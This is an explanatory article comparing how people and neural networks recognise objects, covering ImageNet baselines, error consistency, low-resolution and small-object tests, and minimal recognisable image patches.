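# Object recognition by people and by neural networks: few pixels, unfamiliar images, adversarial changes and reliance on cameras

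## How do people and neural networks recognise objects, and how are they compared?

Object recognition is the ability to tell from an image what an object is, or what kind of thing it is. The same object sends different patterns of light to the eye as the angle, distance and lighting change, and members of one category can look very different from each other. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) gives the example of a Great Dane and a Chihuahua. People still recognise objects in a fraction of a second. Computer programs were far worse at this than people until the 2010s, when neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, improved quickly. The best networks now match or beat people on clear, ordinary photographs. But they can fail on images that people find easy, which matters for machines such as cars that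 rely on cameras to detect what is in front of them.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a set of labels. The image is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore consists of 150,528 numbers.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a network built at Microsoft whose first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a set of 147 weights, one for every number in a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A large total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which in the first layer is usually an edge or a bit of texture. The program then shrinks negative totals, though many networks set them to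 zero instead. Without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum.

The filter moves across the whole image in this way, and the totals form a new, smaller grid that serves as the input to the next layer. In this network the grid shrinks from 224 positions a side to 14, so each number in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph. The last three of the 19 layers combine everything into 1,000 scores, one per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

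$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for label $i$. If there were only three labels, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a photograph of something that isn't on the list of labels still gets a label, sometimes with a high probability.

Training a neural network starts with random weights and a large collection of labelled photographs. The program runs a batch of photographs through the network and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then uses backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 128 and went through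 1.2 million photographs about 80 times, which took about 750,000 steps and three to four weeks. The procedure doesn't specify which features of a photograph the network should use, so the network can learn to use any that lower the loss.

The network just described is a convolutional network. In each layer, it applies the same small filters across the whole image, building up from local detail. Most early comparisons with people used such networks. A vision transformer instead cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer on.

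A vision-language model learns from images and text, and can label or describe images in words. Many of these models score how well an image fits each of several phrases, so a user can supply new labels without further training. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested a model called CoCa this way on a standard set of photographs, and it was right on 94.2% of them. Vision-language models often contain a vision transformer, so the families overlap.

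### How people recognise objects

The human retina samples finely at the centre of gaze and coarsely towards the edges. People make up for this by moving their eyes, typically once every 200 to 250 milliseconds according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. Signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons respond to edges and their orientation. They continue through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where neural activity differs between objects but changes little when an object moves, turns or grows. Researchers call this route the ventral stream, and it remains the standard account of object recognition. *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition* describes newer evidence that a second route, better known for guiding action, may also contribute.

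People recognise objects quickly. According to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, they can report an animal in a natural scene 250 milliseconds after the picture appears, and their eyes can move selectively towards one after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Several researchers have concluded that a single forward sweep through the ventral stream might be enough for recognition, much as a classifier processes an image in a single pass.

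The brain also has feedback connections, which run from later areas to earlier ones and seem to matter most when the image is poor. In the studies that Wardle and Baker review, recordings of brain activity show which object a person is looking at within 100 milliseconds of the object appearing, but for partly hidden objects that information peaks much later. The surrounding scene helps people recognise degraded objects only after about 320 milliseconds, which suggests that feedback is involved. Most standard classifiers have no comparable connections.

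### ImageNet and the claim that networks beat people

Most comparisons trace back to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. It scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017 (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

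The human error rate used for comparison with these results came mainly from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had two people learn the labels and then take the test. The first practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 more and had an error rate of 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same photographs for GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Of the first person's errors, 37% were confusions between similar species or breeds (the list has more than 120 kinds of dog), and another 24% came from not realising that a label existed. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, while the first person made no such errors.

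In February 2015 He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% from six networks combined, and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance. Many accounts instead credit ResNet, a network that reached 3.57% later that year. Neither figure shows that networks recognise objects better than people in general. The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 photographs, so it has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, far more than the 0.16 points between it and the February result. He and colleagues also warned that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognised easily.

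In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year on a better test, comparing models with five trained people. Experts accepted every correct label for a photograph, whereas ImageNet allows only one. Only the newest models matched the best person. On the 590 labels for objects rather than organisms, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model.

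Two years later Vasudevan and colleagues compared the same best-performing person with two newer models, ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, on 1,000 photographs. ViT-3B is a vision transformer with 3 billion weights, and Greedy Soups averages the weights of several trained networks.

| Share correct | All labels | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
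| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Networks have caught up with people on ImageNet, where the person's remaining lead over Greedy Soups on objects is about one photograph. The same team examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B made on a larger set and found that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. In one case a model had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel that ImageNet lists as dough. But about 40% of the real mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the labels.

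### The forced-choice experiment

ImageNet's labels include dog breeds such as the komondor, so it partly tests specialist knowledge. To compare vision alone, researchers usually have people and networks choose from a short list of everyday names. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used 16, among them airplane, bottle, chair, clock, dog and truck. A person in their laboratory saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 200, and clicked on one of the 16 names. The networks received the same images. They had learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the labels under each everyday name and took the name with the largest sum as the network's answer. Guessing at random would score 6.25%. The team ran twelve such experiments, mostly with five or six people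 each, and collected 82,880 human answers. Researchers still judge new models against data from this procedure, for example in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

Viewing time can affect how people compare with networks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that a classifier makes one pass through its layers, which doesn't correspond to any number of milliseconds. Two hundred milliseconds allow a person about one glance, and the mask cuts feedback in the brain short as far as an experimenter can. This makes the comparison with a network that has no feedback more equal. It also puts people at a disadvantage, because a driver can look twice, and people's advantage on objects in unusual poses depends on having enough time.

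The number of labels in each category also matters when researchers convert a network's answers into broader categories such as "dog". Suppose an image is so poor that a network spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 ImageNet labels. More than 100 of those labels are dog breeds, so adding up the probabilities gives "dog" more than 10%, while a category with only one label gets 0.1%. The answer will then be "dog" whatever the image shows. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, averaged the probabilities instead, which removes this advantage.

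The choice of images can distort a comparison the most. Vasudevan and colleagues put together 68 photographs that at least three of four strong models had got badly wrong, starting from the mistakes of ViT-3B. ViT-3B therefore scores zero on this set by construction, while most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, get between 10 and 25 right. AlexNet scores higher because the photographs were not chosen for its mistakes, not because it is a better network. The same distortion arises whenever researchers choose images because a network failed on them and then show them to people. Funke and colleagues found that one reported difference between people and networks, on small patches of images, disappeared once both were tested under matched conditions.

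One remedy is to generate the images by rule. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (2018), Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues placed computer models of 24 objects at random angles and sizes on unrelated backgrounds, so that the scene could not reveal the object. Their 1,472 participants saw each image for 100 milliseconds and chose between two objects. The networks confused the same pairs of objects as people did, but their errors did not predict which individual images people would find hard.

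Researchers use three terms to describe the harder images in such tests. A distortion is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or low contrast, made without regard to any particular model. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often too slightly for people to notice.

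### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different images. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to measure this. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share that their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, it equals $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

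Two observers who are each 90% correct would agree by chance on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Over 100 images, each makes ten errors and they share three of them, compared with one expected by chance. If they shared all ten, kappa would be 1.

On images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections modelled on the brain's, scored no higher with people (0.066) but reached 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks failed on largely the same images, which differed from those that people failed on. A low kappa is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high kappa is weaker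 evidence that they work alike, because different methods can produce the same errors.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal accuracies limit how high kappa, the measure of error consistency, can be. If one observer is 90% correct and the other 60%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the less accurate observer gets every image wrong that the more accurate one does. People are usually closer in accuracy to each other than to networks, which by itself raises the kappa between people. The measure is also noisy: with 400 images, the margin of uncertainty is about as wide as the gap between people and networks in earlier work. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed that work, the gap remained, but many of the differences between networks did not. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty where accuracy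 is around 75%.

Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person labels a cat as a dog and a network labels it as a truck, the two count as agreeing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong.

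## How few pixels do people need, and how few do networks need?

Lowering a photograph's resolution, the number of pixels it contains, is one of the simplest ways to make it harder to recognise. A program blurs the photograph slightly and then keeps only a coarse grid of pixels, such as 32 by 32. A colour image that size has 3,072 numbers, about a fiftieth of what a classifier with a 224 by 224 pixel input normally receives. Distant objects, cheap cameras and heavy cropping produce images like this.

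Experimenters enlarge the small images before showing them to people, and smooth over the boundaries between pixels because visible squares make recognition harder. For networks, a program has to enlarge the images to the size of the network's input. Enlarging an image adds no information in either case.

### Scenes and objects at 32 by 32 pixels

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the best-known measurements in *80 million tiny images* (2008). They wanted to know how far they could shrink photographs for a very large collection. Six people sorted 585 colour photographs into 15 types of scene, such as bedroom, kitchen, coast, forest, highway and office. Each photograph appeared at one of five resolutions (8, 16, 32, 64 or 256 pixels a side), and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

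At 32 by 32 pixels, people were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Their accuracy was only about 7 percentage points higher at 256 by 256, which has 64 times as many pixels, but it fell rapidly below 32 by 32. Even at the highest resolution, accuracy did not reach 100% because the 15 types overlap. For example, a photograph of a street can also fit "inside city".

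Another six people did the same test with grey photographs and needed about 64 by 64 pixels. A grey pixel is one number instead of three, so a grey image that size has 4,096 numbers, close to the 3,072 in the colour image. Torralba and colleagues concluded that people need roughly 3,000 numbers for this task, whether or not the image is in colour. Twelve people is a small sample, and all of them could choose from a list. People who had to describe the scene without one might need more.

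The same team also asked four people whether photographs shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side contained a car. Each person saw 200 to 400 photographs, taken from a 2006 contest for computer programs. People missed about 10% of the cars but did clearly better than the best programs in the contest, which used the full-resolution photographs. The result shows how much information a tiny image holds, but it doesn't show how people compare with modern networks, because those programs came six years before AlexNet.

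People can also name individual objects at this size. Torralba and colleagues had people outline and label the objects in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and more than 80% of the labels were correct. A follow-up, *How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009), found that observers could report four to five objects per scene with 80% accuracy.

The figure of 32 by 32 is an average, and some photographs need far more. In *Fixations on Low-Resolution Images*, an eye-tracking study, Judd, Durand and Torralba ranked 168 photographs by the lowest resolution at which one of the three could understand them. Photographs of a single large object or a simple landscape needed a height of 16 to 32 pixels, those with several objects 32 to 64, and those with many small details 64 to 128. These are one person's informal estimates, but they fit the eye-tracking results from 64 participants. Two people viewing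 the same photograph looked at more of the same places as its resolution rose, up to a height of 16 to 64 pixels, after which the overlap stayed about the same. Where people looked in a low-resolution version also predicted where others looked in a sharper one, so even a blurry image can be enough for people to find the parts of a scene that deserve attention.

### The role of context

Many of the objects that people name in tiny images are unrecognisable when cut out. The blog post *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011) reproduces one of Torralba's examples, a sink that covers about 8 by 4 pixels. An observer labelled it correctly because the rest of the picture looked like a bathroom. It is slightly puzzling that observers could identify the type of scene, since the objects that distinguish a bathroom from other rooms were also too small to recognise on their own. Probably the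 overall layout and colours suggest the scene, the scene suggests which objects to expect, and each object that fits makes the scene more certain.

In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) shrank photographs to 32 pixels on the longer side, which left some faces with only four pixels. They asked participants to name an object from its own pixels, from its surroundings with the object hidden, or from both. The surroundings alone were about as useful as the object alone. Neither was enough for accurate recognition, but people were quite reliable when they had both. In photographs of about 320 by 320 pixels, the surroundings mattered much less because the object itself was clear enough to recognize.

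When people name a tiny object correctly, they are partly guessing from what is usually found in such a place. The guess is often right because most scenes are ordinary, but it would be less reliable for an object that doesn't belong there, such as a mattress on a motorway. People's high accuracy on tiny photographs of ordinary scenes is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on unusual ones.

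### Faces and images of a few pixels

Researchers often cite even smaller numbers for faces. Judd and colleagues summarise four earlier studies as showing that people can reliably tell gender and emotion from a face of 16 by 16 pixels. Both tasks have only a few possible answers, and a face that fills the image is easier to judge than one somewhere in a scene. Identifying the person is a different task, and the number of pixels it takes depends on how many people it could be.

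The lowest figure is a single pixel, from *How low can you go?* (2019), in which Searston, Thompson and colleagues reduced hundreds of images of paintings, birds and faces to eight resolutions. On average across the three kinds of image, people recognised individual images better than chance at one pixel, and could tell categories apart at 2 by 2 pixels. But one pixel is just one colour, which can help a person distinguish one painting from another but doesn't show what the painting depicts. Doing better than chance is also a much lower standard than the 80% accuracy in Torralba's experiments.

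These results are consistent, because the number of pixels people need depends on the task and on how accurately they must do it. One colour can be enough to pick out an image, 16 by 16 pixels can be enough to see that a face is smiling, and sorting ordinary scenes takes about 32 by 32.

### Networks that learn from small images

Networks do very well on small images if they were trained on small images. The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network learns from 50,000 of them, and researchers test it on the other 10,000.

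Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had 60 students take the same test. Each labelled 1,000 photographs without a time limit, and every photograph was seen by six of them. They could practise on the training photographs for as long as they liked, though none went through all 50,000.

The students were right 93.91% of the time on average, and the best student in each of the ten groups averaged 95.78%. The best network, a convolutional network with unusually many filters in each layer, scored 96.96%. LeNet, a much older and simpler design, scored 80.86%. Most of the photographs that nobody got right were not blurred or noisy. People confused similar animals, such as cats with dogs and deer with horses, and the best network made fewer of these mistakes. The network scores are from 2018, and newer networks can do better.

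Ho-Phuoc also reported that people were still ahead of networks on easy photographs. All six people were right on 7,929 photographs, and the best network was right on 98.64% of those. But this comparison favours people, who score 100% because the set contains only photographs that they all got right. The same kind of selection hurt ViT-3B, which scored zero on photographs chosen because it got them wrong.

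A fairer comparison is between the network and one person on the photographs that the other five people all got right. On 1,247 photographs, exactly one of the six people was wrong, which averages about 208 per person. The sixth person was therefore right on 7,929 of 8,137 photographs, or 97.4%. The network was right on about 98.4% of such photographs, assuming that it did as well on the extra 208 as on the harder photographs in general. People therefore appeared to have a lead on easy photographs because of how Ho-Phuoc chose those photographs.

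The human advantage reappeared when the test photographs differed from the training photographs. Ho-Phuoc added random noise to the test set, with a standard deviation of 5% of the full brightness range, and the best network's accuracy fell from 96.96% to 60.90%. One person labelled 1,000 of the noisy photographs and got 90.1% right. The size of the gap is uncertain because only one person took the noisy test. The resolution was the same in both tests, so the small number of pixels cannot explain the network's 36-point drop in accuracy.

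CIFAR-10 shows that networks can recognise objects in small images when trained on them, at least with ten categories. Whether a network trained on large images can recognise objects in small ones is a separate question, because the change in image size is a distribution shift. This situation is more common in practice, since few people train a separate network for distant or badly recorded objects.

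### Networks that learn from larger images

*LR0.FM* (2025), by Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, is the most thorough test of this second situation. It compared 66 versions of ten vision-language models, including CLIP, SigLIP, CoCa and EVA-CLIP, on 15 collections of photographs and drawings. Some collections contain everyday objects, while others contain satellite images, textures, dishes, flowers, pet breeds, 100 types of aircraft or 196 types of car.

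The models received no further training for these tests. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers and a phrase such as "a photo of a vulture" into another list of the same length. A program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the label with the highest total is the answer. The team averaged over several phrasings for each label, using 80 for ImageNet, including "a low resolution photo of a" followed by the label.

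Pathak and colleagues shrank every image to 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels a side, then enlarged it to each model's normal input size, usually 224 by 224. Accuracy barely changed at 128 by 128, began to fall at 64 by 64 and dropped steeply below 32 by 32. The table gives the average over all 15 collections for one version of EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer, with and without a repair the team developed.

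| Resolution | Original model | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| 128 by 128 | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| 64 by 64 | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| 32 by 32 | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 16 by 16 | 28.1% | 31.3% |

To compare models of different overall accuracy, researchers usually divide a model's accuracy at low resolution by its accuracy at full resolution. This can be misleading. One version of a model called ALBEF was right on 2.7% of the aircraft at full resolution and on 1% at 16 by 16 pixels. With 100 types of aircraft, 1% is what guessing would give, yet the model appears to have kept 37% of its ability. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by a factor that shrinks towards zero when a model was close to guessing in the first place:

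$$\Gamma = \frac{A_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{full}}}\left(1 - e^{-200\,(A_{\text{full}} - 1/C)^2}\right)$$

Here $A_{\text{low}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the accuracies at low and full resolution, and $C$ is the number of labels. For ALBEF on aircraft, the score falls from 37% to about 2%. For a model well above chance, the factor is close to 1, so the score barely changes.

By this measure, larger models lost less accuracy, and the convolutional versions of CLIP lost the most. The quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered collection, mostly did better than those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more pairs of images and text. SigLIP was trained on 10 billion pairs and still did worse than several models trained on far less data. These comparisons are between existing models that differ in several ways at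 once, so they show correlation more than causation.

A model that is better on clear photographs can be a worse choice for poor ones. Fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP, which had extra training for a particular task, were less robust than the versions without it. Models with a larger input, such as 336 by 336 pixels, also tended to do worse on tiny images than their counterparts with an input of 224 by 224. This is probably because a tiny image has to be enlarged more to fill the larger input, which makes it look even less like a sharp photograph.

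Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. EVA-CLIP confused vultures with bald eagles and bubbles with balloons, as a person might with so few pixels. Pathak and colleagues support this with examples instead of a count, and some are less convincing than others, such as a confusion between a church and a volcano. If the pattern holds in general, plain accuracy makes the models look worse than they are, because confusing two birds of prey lowers it as much as confusing a bird with a truck.

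The team also found that EVA-CLIP's early layers, which handle fine detail, responded very differently to small and large versions of an image, while the later layers differed less. Based on this, they devised a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a set of adjustable numbers to the representation of each patch before every block of layers. Training adjusts these numbers until the output for a shrunken image resembles the original model's output for the sharp version. The training images came from an image generator, with 30 pictures for each of 7,000 captions, so this training used none of the test photographs.

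At 16 by 16 pixels the repair recovered 3.2 of the 41.5 points that EVA-CLIP had lost, and at 32 by 32 it recovered 0.6 of 16.1. It lowered accuracy at full resolution by about half a point. Another model, MetaCLIP, gained more, from 23.4% to 30.2% at 16 by 16 pixels, but lost 1.5 points on sharp images. Changing the model's own weights instead reduced its robustness, and so did using programs to restore missing detail before recognition. In a separate comparison, the best of these programs lowered EVA-CLIP's accuracy at 16 by 16 pixels from 25.0% to 20.9%, probably because it added incorrect details.

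Some of the lost accuracy must come from the mismatch with training, because the repair improves results without adding pixels to the test images. It is unclear how much of the loss this mismatch explains. The loss that remains after the repair may come from information missing from the small images, or a small adjustment may not achieve what full training on small images would. Training the same network from the start on 32 by 32 versions of the same photographs would help to distinguish these two explanations.

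The 16 points that EVA-CLIP lost at 32 by 32 pixels can't be compared directly with the 7 points that people lost in Torralba's experiment, because the tasks were very different. Torralba's participants chose among 15 familiar kinds of scene, while the models chose among as many as 1,000 labels, including types of aircraft that most people couldn't name in a sharp photograph. *LR0.FM* shows that these models get much worse below 64 by 64 pixels, but Pathak and colleagues tested no people, so it doesn't show that people would do better on the same images.

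### Small objects in large photographs

An object can also have few pixels because it takes up a small part of a large photograph. This is closer to what a car or drone encounters, and most of the recent tests of vision-language models have used images of this kind.

For networks, as for people, resolution matters little when the question is about the scene as a whole. *VisualOverload* (2025) presents a set of questions about very crowded images of roughly 8 million pixels each, and reports that shrinking the images to the equivalent of 640 by 480 pixels lowered the accuracy of several InternVL3 models only modestly. However, accuracy at reading text depended strongly on resolution.

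Questions about the small objects themselves are harder. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 18,204 multiple-choice questions about objects that cover at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32 by 32 square. The photographs show traffic, views from the air and underwater scenes. People scored 82.50%, and GPT-5.2, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 58.97%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2 is a year old and OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the gap may have changed.

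The gap is uneven across tasks. These are the results for traffic scenes:

| Task | People | GPT-5.2 | Best model on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the categories present | 76.2% | 44.8% | 57.6% |
| Count all small objects | 76.2% | 61.9% | 72.4% |
| Name an object's category | 90.5% | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| Give an object's coordinates | 100% | 46.1% | 89.7% |
| Count the objects of one category | 81.0% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
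| Name an object by its position, such as the topmost | 85.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

People were clearly better than the models at naming objects, but not at counting them. The coordinates task is probably a poor measure of vision. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 87.1% on it, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and larger model from the same company, got 24.9%, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because the two models express coordinates in different formats, only one of which matches the answers.

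The human scores also seem to rest on very few answers. The figures for traffic scenes correspond exactly to 16, 17, 18, 19 and 21 correct answers out of 21, and the underwater figures fit only 7 questions per task. If those numbers are right, people answered about 320 questions in total. The margin of error on the overall score would then be about 4 points either way, much less than the gap of 23.5 points, but a single answer could account for a difference on one task. Han and colleagues don't say in their main text who these people were or how long they had to answer.

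Larger models and extra training helped only modestly. Among InternVL3.5 models, increasing the model size from 1 billion to 14 billion weights raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, depending on the type of scene. Further training on 11,226 examples about small objects improved a small model by less than 2 points.

Part of the problem may be that online services shrink photographs before the model receives them. Vohra and Xu (2026) studied this resizing in *Know When to Zoom*. Current Claude models, for example, get at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side and often fewer. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches the model. Some of the photographs that Han and colleagues used were over 4,700 pixels wide, so some of the small objects may have lost pixels in the same way.

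Vohra and Xu gave models a kind of eye test. They printed random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain backgrounds of four sizes, and found the letter height at which each model read half the codes correctly. All seven models could do this with letters 6 pixels high or smaller on a background 1,024 pixels wide. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels high on that background, but 12 pixels high on one 8,000 pixels wide. The letters were equally clear in both files, and most of the difference came from the service shrinking the larger one.

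They then asked 601 questions about small objects in real photographs and compared sending the whole photograph with sending an overview plus up to nine enlarged sections, or tiles. Tiles raised the accuracy of the two Claude and two Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because OpenAI's service had rejected 215 of the whole photographs as too large. When the service accepted the whole photograph, the model was right 79% of the time.

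Shrinking explains only part of the gain from tiles, though. Claude received the photograph at full size for about half of the questions, and tiles still added 5.3 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 12.2 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. A model can apparently miss an object even when it receives all of the object's pixels. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles help because the object then fills more of each image. People do something similar when they turn their eyes towards a small object.

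The models also differed in how they responded when a detail was lost. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them. Claude and Gemini each responded to about half of these questions by saying that the image didn't show enough detail. Gemini gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 43% to 48% of all these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A program could therefore zoom in when Claude's answer expresses uncertainty, and doing so gave almost the same accuracy as always using tiles. This would work less well with Gemini.

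Vohra and Xu tested no people, so their results can't show whether a person would do better with the same photographs. The results do show that a wrong answer about a small object can have at least two causes, one of which is easy to fix. But zooming in only helps if the original photograph has more detail than the model received, so it can't help with a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels in the camera's own image.

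## What is the smallest piece of an image that people and networks can recognise?

Cutting smaller and smaller pieces out of a photograph can show which details matter for recognition, unlike shrinking the whole photograph, which removes detail everywhere at once. A person may recognise an eagle from a patch that contains only its head or part of a wing, but fail when the patch is slightly smaller. A patch at this limit is a minimal recognisable image, often called a MIRC.

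Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, used such patches to argue that human vision relies on features and processes that computer models lack. Their argument has held up only in part, because later researchers found that networks also have sharp limits, though on different patches.

### The search for minimal patches

Ullman and colleagues started with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object, including an airplane, an eagle and a pair of glasses. They made five reduced versions of each photograph. Four were crops that kept 80% of the width and height, one from each corner, and the fifth showed the whole image at 20% lower resolution. If at least half of the people who saw a version could name the object, the researchers reduced that version in the same five ways and showed the results to other people. A version was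 minimal if it met this 50% threshold but none of its own five reduced versions did.

About 14,000 people took part online and together saw 3,553 patches. Each person saw only one patch from each photograph, because anyone who had seen a larger piece would already know the answer. They could look for as long as they liked at each patch, which a program had smoothly enlarged to 100 by 100 pixels.

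The minimal patches were typically about 15 samples a side, where a sample is one independent grey value. A typical patch therefore contains about 225 numbers, while people need roughly 3,000 to sort small photographs of whole scenes. This comparison favours the patches because they were the most informative of several hundred from each photograph.

To measure how much recognition fell just below the limit, the researchers took the share of people who recognised each minimal patch and subtracted the lowest share who recognised any of its reduced versions. The difference averaged 57 percentage points, so a patch that 80% of people recognised might have a slightly reduced version that only 23% did.

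Choosing the worst of five versions exaggerates the drop somewhat. Each recognition rate comes from only about 40 answers, so some rates are too low by chance, and the worst version is often one of those. By a rough calculation, this adds about 9 percentage points to the drop, which leaves most of it unexplained. Reducing the side length by 20% also removes more than a third of the samples, since a 15 by 15 patch becomes 12 by 12.

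Even so, the recognition rate drops surprisingly sharply. If different people relied on different cues, some would fail early and others late, and the rate would fall gradually. Ullman and colleagues therefore concluded that people share similar visual representations despite their different experience. They also argued that minimal patches reveal features that whole photographs hide. A person who misses one feature in a whole photograph can use another, but every feature in a minimal patch is essential.

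### Models on the human patches

The team tested five models on these patches. One was HMAX, which imitates the ventral stream of the primate brain. Three used hand-designed features, and only one was a deep convolutional network.

The main measure was the recognition gap, the difference in recognition rate between a minimal patch and its slightly reduced version:

$$\text{recognition gap} = r_{\text{minimal}} - r_{\text{reduced}}$$

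Funke and colleagues report 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. The human figure is higher than the 0.57 average above, probably because the comparison used pairs of patches with especially large drops.

The models were also bad at recognising the minimal patches. Their precision was low, so many of the patches a model labelled as an eagle, for example, showed something else. This may be because the models had been trained only on whole objects, never on an isolated piece of a wing. The team therefore trained them on patches as well, which improved their results, but the models still did worse than people.

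Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models lacked features and processes that are "critical for recognition". They suspected that people first form a rough idea of what a patch might show and then check the patch for details specific to that object. This process would require feedback in the brain.

Later experiments on viewing time fit this idea. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed people minimal patches for between 200 and 2,000 milliseconds, or for as long as they wanted. When a mask followed the patch, recognition improved gradually with viewing time. Even with unlimited time, people recognised minimal patches only about as often as whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds. But slow recognition could also have a cause other than feedback. *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations* (Gruber, Ullman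 and Ahissar, 2021) proposes an explanation based on eye movements, which also take time.

### Patches selected by a network

The comparison of recognition gaps had a more serious problem. Ullman and colleagues had chosen each patch because people's recognition dropped sharply if the patch was reduced any further. There was no reason to expect a model's recognition to drop at the same point, and it could drop just as sharply at a different one.

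Funke and colleagues tested this by letting a network, BagNet-33, select its own patches. BagNet-33 is a convolutional network that classifies an image from pieces of 33 by 33 pixels, so it can handle very small images. If the network gave the correct label a probability above 0.5, a program cropped the image or lowered its resolution in several ways and continued with the version the network recognised best. The search ended when the probability of the correct label was below 0.5 for every reduced version.

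On the ten original photographs, the average gap was 0.99. For the glasses, the probability of the correct label fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The team also found a large gap on ImageNet photographs. They compared each minimal patch with its best reduced version, which should make the gap smaller than comparing it with the worst, as Ullman and colleagues did.

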